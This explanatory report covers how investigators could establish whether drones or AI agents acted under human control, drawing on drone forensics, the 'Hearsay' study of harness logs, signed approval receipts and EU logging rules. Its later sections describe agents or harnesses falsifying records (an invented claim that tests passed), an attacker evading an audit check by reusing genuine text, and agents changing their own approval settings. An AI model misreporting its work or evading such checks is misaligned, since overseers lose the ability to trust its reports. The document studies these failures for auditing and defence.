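| A reaction too fast for a person | Use of automation for that reaction | A person may have approved the attack earlier |
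| More attacks than operators could handle | Use of automation | One decision may have covered many attacks |
| Intercepted orders | The authorised mode, or an intention to use a mode | The crew may not have carried out the order |

Kallenborn considers the lack of any capacity for remote input strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. That is right about the drone's flight, but it doesn't establish who chose the target. A person could select a bridge and load its coordinates into a drone that has no receiver. Examiners also have to look for more than an antenna, because many drones in Ukraine receive commands through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Most of that fibre may be lying several kilometres away.

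He also treats a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. This inference works for drones that recognise vehicles or people in camera images, but not for the Israeli-made Harpy, which the UN panel also reported in Libya. The Harpy searches for radar transmissions and attacks their source, which engineers could automate long before modern AI chips existed.

The same UN report reproduces an examination of recovered fragments. After an air strike killed cadets at a military academy in Tripoli on 4 January 2020, a technical committee of the Tripoli government inspected the site. It identified the fragments as parts of a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese laser-guided missile, and concluded that a drone had carried out the attack. The fragments are direct evidence of the missile, but the use of a drone is a reasonable inference.

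Neither finding is enough to determine the control mode. A laser-guided missile generally steers towards a laser spot on the target, which must be held there. An operator usually does this through a camera, but software could in principle choose the target or hold the laser on it, and the fragments would look the same either way. The committee also belonged to one side in the war and had an interest in establishing that the other side was responsible.

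An unexploded drone with a readable log could reveal much more. Suppose examiners recover one with a radio receiver, a camera, an AI chip and these log entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 11:42:03 | Operator marks object 5 |
| 11:42:10 | Radio link lost |
| 11:42:16 | Object 5 reacquired |
| 11:42:31 | Impact |

Under the US directive's definitions, this drone would probably be semi-autonomous, because the first entry shows that a person had already selected object 5. Without that entry, the chip and the last three entries would suggest an autonomous attack, since the drone found and hit its target with no link to an operator. If the entry at 11:42:16 had read "object 9 acquired", the software would have switched to a target nobody had marked.

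The examiners would still need the drone's firmware or manual to establish whether "marks" means selecting a target for attack or only labelling an object on the map. They would also have to check that object 5 was the same vehicle before and after the link failed.

An intercepted order at 11:30 to "send them in on automatic" would be good evidence of what a commander wanted, and a reply confirming the setting would be better. But soldiers use words such as "autonomous" in more than one sense, as the Patriot briefing illustrates. Kallenborn also suggests studying a state's doctrine, training and public statements, which can show whether a claim is plausible but are too general to establish which mode a particular drone was in at a particular time.

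### Inferring the mode from speed and numbers

The behaviour of the weapons is sometimes the only evidence, for example when every drone has exploded. Altmann says that remote control involves seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought, while an autonomous weapon could react within seconds or fractions of a second. If a vehicle turns and a drone follows it 0.1 seconds later, no distant operator made that correction. However, an operator may have chosen the vehicle a minute earlier and left the pursuit to the software. Fast steering is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or the software chose the target. A drone turning to attack a vehicle within half a second of it first coming into view from behind a building would be stronger evidence that the software chose it.

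The argument from numbers can be made precise. Suppose observers record 60 separate attacks in 60 seconds, and a person needs 10 seconds to decide on each. The decisions take 600 seconds of human work. One operator can supply 60 seconds of work in that minute, so the attacking force needs at least 10 operators working without a pause. More generally, for *n* attacks in a period *T*, with a decision time *d* for each, the minimum number of operators is

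*N = nd / T*

rounded up to a whole number. Operators who spend half their time moving between screens and waiting for video would have to number at least 20.

If intelligence shows that the force had only four operators, and each decision took 10 seconds, they could have decided on at most 24 of the 60 attacks in that minute. The other 36 would seem to have had no human decision behind them. But this result depends heavily on the assumed decision time. If each decision took 4 seconds, the operators could have handled all 60 attacks, and an investigator would have evidence of hasty decisions but could not infer unsupervised operation.

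The calculation also assumes that the operators made their decisions in the same minute as the attacks, but they could have chosen fixed targets earlier. One person could spend 10 seconds on each of 60 fuel tanks the evening before, finish in 10 minutes, and load a route into each drone. All 60 drones could arrive within a minute the next morning. A person would have selected every target, although someone judging by the number of attacks per minute would conclude otherwise.

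The inference fails even for mobile targets if an operator can approve them as a group. An operator watching a column of 60 lorries could take 10 seconds to approve an attack on the whole column and let the software assign one drone to each lorry. The attack would then need one operator instead of ten. This could still count as a human choice under the US directive, but it would not satisfy a treaty that required a separate decision for each target.

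Observers can strengthen the inference by finding out when each target first became visible. If 60 lorries left separate shelters during the same minute, nobody could have selected them individually the evening before, and they did not form a column that an operator could approve at a glance. The minimum of 10 operators would then be much harder to dispute. Someone might still have approved an attack on any lorry that left a shelter, but then the software would have selected the individual targets.

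Even this evidence would leave open whether somebody was watching the attacks with a finger on a stop button.

### Encryption, self-destruction and planted evidence

Commercial drones are easier to analyse because examiners often have reference copies of their software. Military drones are less familiar, and Kallenborn warns that they may use encryption. If the log is encrypted, examiners can still inspect the receiver and the chips, but these mostly show what the drone could do. They might recover the key from the hardware, as the Berlin researchers did with a Tesla computer. Otherwise they need help from the state that built the drone. That state could release the key for one log without revealing its source code. A refusal would not prove that the state was hiding something in that log, since the same key might open others.

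Some drones destroy themselves to keep their technology from the enemy, and an attack drone is usually destroyed when it hits its target. The drones that are recovered may therefore be a misleading sample. Suppose an army launches 50 remotely controlled and 50 autonomous drones. Jamming brings down 20 of the remotely controlled ones intact, but only two of the autonomous ones, which don't need a radio link. The rest explode. Examiners would find 22 drones, 20 of them remotely controlled, and might conclude that about 90 percent of the attack was under human control, when the true share was half.

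The people who recover a drone are often its intended victims, and they may want to show that their enemy broke the rules. They could install different firmware, edit the log or add an AI chip. Having an independent team collect the drone would reduce this risk. If that is impossible, the finders could photograph the drone where it fell and seal it. Examiners from several countries could then open it together and each keep a copy of the memory, as the parties did in the Key Largo case.

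A log signed by the drone's security chip would be much harder to forge than an unsigned one. A valid signature on the firmware is less useful, because the finders could have copied the signed firmware from another drone. Similar findings from several drones that different groups recovered in different places would be more persuasive than one striking find.

Even honest, competent examiners can mistake evidence of a capability for evidence of its use. Suppose someone recovered an intact Kargu-2 from a warehouse in Tripoli and found software that could select targets without an operator. This would contradict the manufacturer's reported denial, but not Demir's narrower denial that the drone had attacked in that way in Libya. To test Demir's denial, investigators would need a drone that had taken part in the fighting, with a log that recorded its mode and whether anyone had chosen its target.

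## Experiments on the records of AI agents

A researcher can check whether a software agent's log is accurate by giving the agent a harmless task, recording independently what it does, and comparing that recording with the log. Nobody can repeat an attack in Libya to check a drone's log in the same way.

### How an agent's approval mode is set

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model its task, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. The harness also determines whether a person must approve a command before it runs. It usually writes the log too, so the only record of the control mode comes from the program that applied it.

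Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a typical range of modes. In one, the user reviews every action. In another, the agent can edit files without asking, but other actions may still need approval. A third skips approval prompts. In a fourth, called "auto" mode, a software classifier takes over much of the user's reviewing.

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a session started in a terminal takes its mode from a start-up option if the user gave one, and otherwise from a settings file. If a project's own settings file specifies auto mode, the program ignores that setting and uses its built-in default, so an investigator who found "auto" there would have found a setting that never took effect. Users can also switch modes during a session.

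The names can also be misleading. Anthropic displays the mode for reviewing every action as "Manual" but stores it as "default". Anthropic notes that the built-in default depends on the user's subscription plan, so a session with no chosen mode may not start in the mode called "default".

Identifying the mode correctly does not show whether a person approved a given action. According to Anthropic's instructions for developers who build their own agents, the program first applies rules that forbid actions, then the mode, then rules that allow actions. A rule allowing the project's test command would let that command run without a prompt, even in a session set to manual approval. If none of these checks decides whether an action may run, the program normally calls a function written by the developer, which might ask a person or decide automatically. A log entry reading "approved" could look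 the same in both cases.

If a user tells the model to "ask me before deleting anything", the model may comply, but the harness will not enforce the request, so such an instruction is not a control mode. Some agents have also been able to change their own approval setting, so the stored setting does not prove that a person chose it.

### Sixteen harnesses and 28 false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether someone who was not present can check a harness's record. They first audited the source code of sixteen harnesses for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the harness, and found none. Thirteen had nothing like it, and the other three had only a log that the harness itself wrote, in one case with a checksum that the harness also computed.

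A language model carried out the audit and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. Another company's model also found no qualifying record and agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample did not include this question. The audit left out Claude Code because its source code is not public.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, one of the sixteen, and made the program falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence in which the agent claimed to have re-run all the tests successfully. All 28 hash chains passed verification, just as a glass box's hash would if its console sent it a false record.

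Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one command per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single command, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 commands were missing from the records, affecting 19 runs. The missing commands probably did no damage, because the harness had rejected nearly all of them, but an investigator could not have learned from the record what the agent had tried to do.

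Across all the harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. Nothing in the misleading records distinguished them from the rest.

### Whether readers notice an altered record

An investigator without a second account can only read the record closely. To test how well this works, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records, each with one item removed, changed or added. They refined their method of altering records over five rounds, until a language model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Readers then judged each version separately.

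| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by flagging a large share of the clean records too. Claude did best overall. The human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, and professional investigators might do better.

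Even Claude's false-alarm rate of 5 percent would be a serious problem if alterations were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are altered. A reader with Claude's rates would flag 49 of these, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about one in eleven flagged records would actually be altered.

Given the full record of a run, the models correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on 74 to 91 percent of the time. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A detailed and correct account of a run is therefore not evidence that the reader has verified the record.

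Claude's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether aider's false records were faithful, Claude flagged all 14 with the invented sentence about tests. When they asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. Claude could not reliably detect omissions even when asked directly. It called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

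### The second writer

A second writer is a party outside the system that keeps its own account of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one from small programs that the harness did not control. One program recorded every message between the harness and the model, and another recorded the processes that the harness started and the files it changed. The researchers compared the resulting ledger with the harness's record. They treated anything found only in the ledger as a possible omission, and anything found only in the record as a possible fabrication or alteration. For example, the sentence about tests that Aider invented appeared in the record but in no message from the model.

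In the main test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparisons caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabricated or changed text flagged none of the 84 clean records, but with so few records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5 percent. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84, all because of real gaps left by SWE-agent.

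In an earlier test, the comparisons caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions named in advance they also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The rules have to allow for text that harnesses legitimately write but that never passes to or from the model. After the researchers added exceptions, only one clean record was still flagged. Because they adjusted the rules after seeing the data, the rules may look better than they are, so the test with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence.

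The mechanical comparison was essential, because the model readers became no better at naming the fault when the researchers simply gave them the ledger along with the record. The ledger delayed each call to the model by only about a thousandth of a second and, as the researchers stored it, took up 2.8 times as much space as the records.

### Where the ledger fails

The ledger of messages does not contain the last result of a run, because that result is never sent back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the main test was to this final output, where it changed a failed software test to a passed one. The log of processes does not contain the output either, but it could have helped because it includes each program's exit code, a number that normally indicates success or failure.

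An attacker who knows the rules can also try to evade the check by reusing genuine text. In one test, a model that had been given the rules and the ledger tried to insert one false item into each of 100 records. The original check caught all 65 attempts that contained new text but none of the 35 that repeated text already in the record. After the first 50 attempts, a one-line repair was added, and the repaired check caught all of the next 50. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

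A harness can mislead the model as well as the auditor. In one experiment, the harness replaced a failed test result with a passing one before the model saw it, so the record and the ledger of messages contained the same false line. Comparing them would not have revealed the change, but the exit codes in the log of processes revealed it in all 11 runs where it happened.

The party operating the ledger could rewrite it too. To guard against this, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the main test, and every copy matched the ledger. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so this protection depends on which records a third company keeps.

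A more basic gap is that the ledger has no independent record of human approvals. It covers messages between the harness and the model, and the harness's actions on the computer, but approvals pass between the user and the harness, where there was no second writer. The checks also did not cover the prompts that the harness wrote. If a harness invented the entry "user approved", the ledger might show that the command ran, but it would contain nothing to compare with the approval.

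The study did not test human approvals. The three end-user products ran with every confirmation answered in advance. Aider's records, for instance, contain questions about running a shell command, each automatically answered "no". An outsider could mistake these entries for a cautious user's choices. Approval entries are probably no more trustworthy than the rest of a log written by the same program, but the study did not measure this.

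### What a checkable approval record contains

Suppose an accounting agent pays three invoices at 15:04:12, one of them to a fraudster. The only relevant log entry is "approved, 15:04:10". The company says its finance manager approved all three payments, but she says she saw only two.

The record first has to identify the approver. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that if an agent uses a person's login, the logs cannot later distinguish the agent's actions from that person's. The manager would need to sign with a separate key that the agent cannot use, perhaps one on her phone, so that her signature is evidence from outside the harness.

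The record must also show her authority. If she could approve payments of up to €5,000 that day, an investigator needs the rule as it stood then, because the limit may have changed since. According to Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, logs often show a call without recording what authority permitted it. The problem grows when one agent passes work to another. They present their design as an architecture, not a tested product. It would record each transfer of authority and prevent the second agent from receiving more than the first had.

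This dispute depends on what the manager saw. If her screen cut off the list after two invoices, she did not knowingly approve the third, even though her approval was genuine. Her phone should therefore sign a hash of the exact text it displayed, along with her answer. A hash supplied by the harness would prove much less, since the harness might have sent different text to her screen. In a similar case in *Hearsay*, the checks missed two changes to a file copy that one harness kept for display. The text sent to the model was unchanged.

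The record should state the scope of the manager's decision, because "yes" could mean this payment, every payment to this supplier, or anything the agent does until the session ends. It should also contain the times of the request and the answer, to show whether the manager had time to read what she approved.

Several of these items appear in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they act. It requires a signed receipt for each decision, including refusals and deferrals. The receipt records the action, the person the agent acts for, the policy applied and the result. If a person gave approval, the receipt also records who they were, what they decided and when. The required fields include the context the system had accumulated, but not the text the approver saw.

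### Proving that no entry is missing

Showing that a record is complete is the hardest requirement, as it was for attacks that a state never seals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and hash chains on a company's own entries cannot establish that an agent took no forbidden action. If the agent made 40 approved payments and another that was not logged, the company's signed log would be the same as if the agent had made only the 40.

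The company's claim that every payment was approved is easier to disprove than to prove. A single payment on the bank statement without a matching approval disproves it, as long as the list of approvals is complete. The bank keeps its own record of payments, although it cannot tell whether anyone approved them. If the company must deposit each approval with an outsider before the payment, it cannot invent one later.

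The same paper questions whether a person should approve every action separately, since repeated requests may encourage people to accept whatever the machine suggests. A manager could instead approve a limited batch, such as "up to 20 payments to registered suppliers, each under €500, before 18:00", and an auditor could compare every payment with those limits. The record should make clear that the manager approved the conditions, not the individual payments.

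### Who signs the receipts

Most of the 2026 proposals use signed receipts of some kind. The strength of a receipt as evidence depends largely on who signs it.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent, called the harness, signs a receipt for each command. If the model reports five search results and the receipt records three, the harness detects the error. It can also detect a command that the model made up or failed to mention. But the harness itself could sign a false receipt, just as aider sealed its false records.

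*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a separate checker that reconstructs each decision about whether an action was authorised. It uses the receipts and the original instructions, but not the code that made the decision. The checker can expose faulty decisions, but it relies on the receipts it gets, so it could not establish that an action had taken place if there was no receipt for it.

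Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for the software company Aurite AI, let customers export a signed ledger and verify it without the vendor's systems. They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the ledger and sign it again. Only a customer with an earlier export could detect the change. They also fixed an error in how their system reported whether an export was complete, and now recommend that it report "incomplete" unless the export is confirmed to be complete.

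Other designs use outside signers. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would withhold an agent's power to carry out high-risk actions until separate services had confirmed that the required conditions were met. In his example, an agent asks to release new software, and a central hub issues a random number for that request. The testing, code-review and security services each sign their findings together with the number and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse them for another release. The hub permits the release only if the tests passed, at least two reviewers approved and no serious security flaws remain.

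This scheme would produce much better evidence of approval than a harness's log, because the reviewers' decisions come from a different system. But it depends on the services being accurate and keeping their keys safe. It also covers only the actions that an organisation has designated high-risk. An agent could still pursue a harmful goal through steps that each follow the rules.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party receiving an agent's action issue a receipt for it. For the accounting agent, that party could be the bank. The receipt would be hard for the agent's owner to forge or delete, but it would be stronger evidence of the action than of the manager's approval, since a bank normally does not see what was on the manager's screen.

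The amount of testing varies. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports controlled experiments with benchmark data on topics such as document versions and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a text that are meant to redirect an agent). The proposal with a separate checker includes an evaluation of a reference implementation. Oswal and Cadeddu have most of their system running in private pilots but say explicitly that their paper is not an evaluation. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept with worked examples. The ledger in *Hearsay* has the strongest test results described here, though not for approvals.

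*Actions with Receipts* warns that receipts can also retain sensitive content or details that identify people. The more precisely a record preserves what an approver saw, the more confidential material it contains. The company could keep the text and deposit only its hash, as states would do with their footage under the treaty proposal.

### How often users let an agent act without approval

Usage data can show which control modes people commonly choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use in their own software. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

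Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that some of them had moved from approving each action to supervising the work and stepping in when necessary. But a session without interruptions could mean either that the user watched carefully and saw nothing wrong or that the user wasn't watching.

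The rise in automatic approval may not mean that people came to trust the agent more. According to the study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's default settings required manual approval at the time. Some users may always have wanted more automation and only later changed the setting. If the company changes the default, the share of automatic approvals could rise without any user making a decision. The comparison by experience also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

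Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber gives an approval rate of 93 percent, which could mean that users click without reading or that most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

A later report by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Only the developer can easily collect data on this scale. Researchers can use such data to find out how common a mode is or how behaviour differs between groups. However, the results may not hold for other companies' agents, and outsiders have to trust how the developer collected and classified the data.

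Aggregate statistics are of little use in an individual dispute. If experienced users choose full automatic approval 40 percent of the time, an investigator would still need the records of a particular session to determine whether the user chose it then. Anthropic's analysis used a tool designed to protect privacy, and its published percentages do not identify individual sessions.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

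Dai and colleagues cite the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as one reason agents' records are becoming more important. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

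Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. One that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that writes ordinary business software would not. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as autonomous weapons.

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, but an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery. The National Law Review reports the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

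Article 12 does not require a second writer or a separate entry for every human approval. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, however, it requires the logs to name the people who verified each result. The Act also generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.
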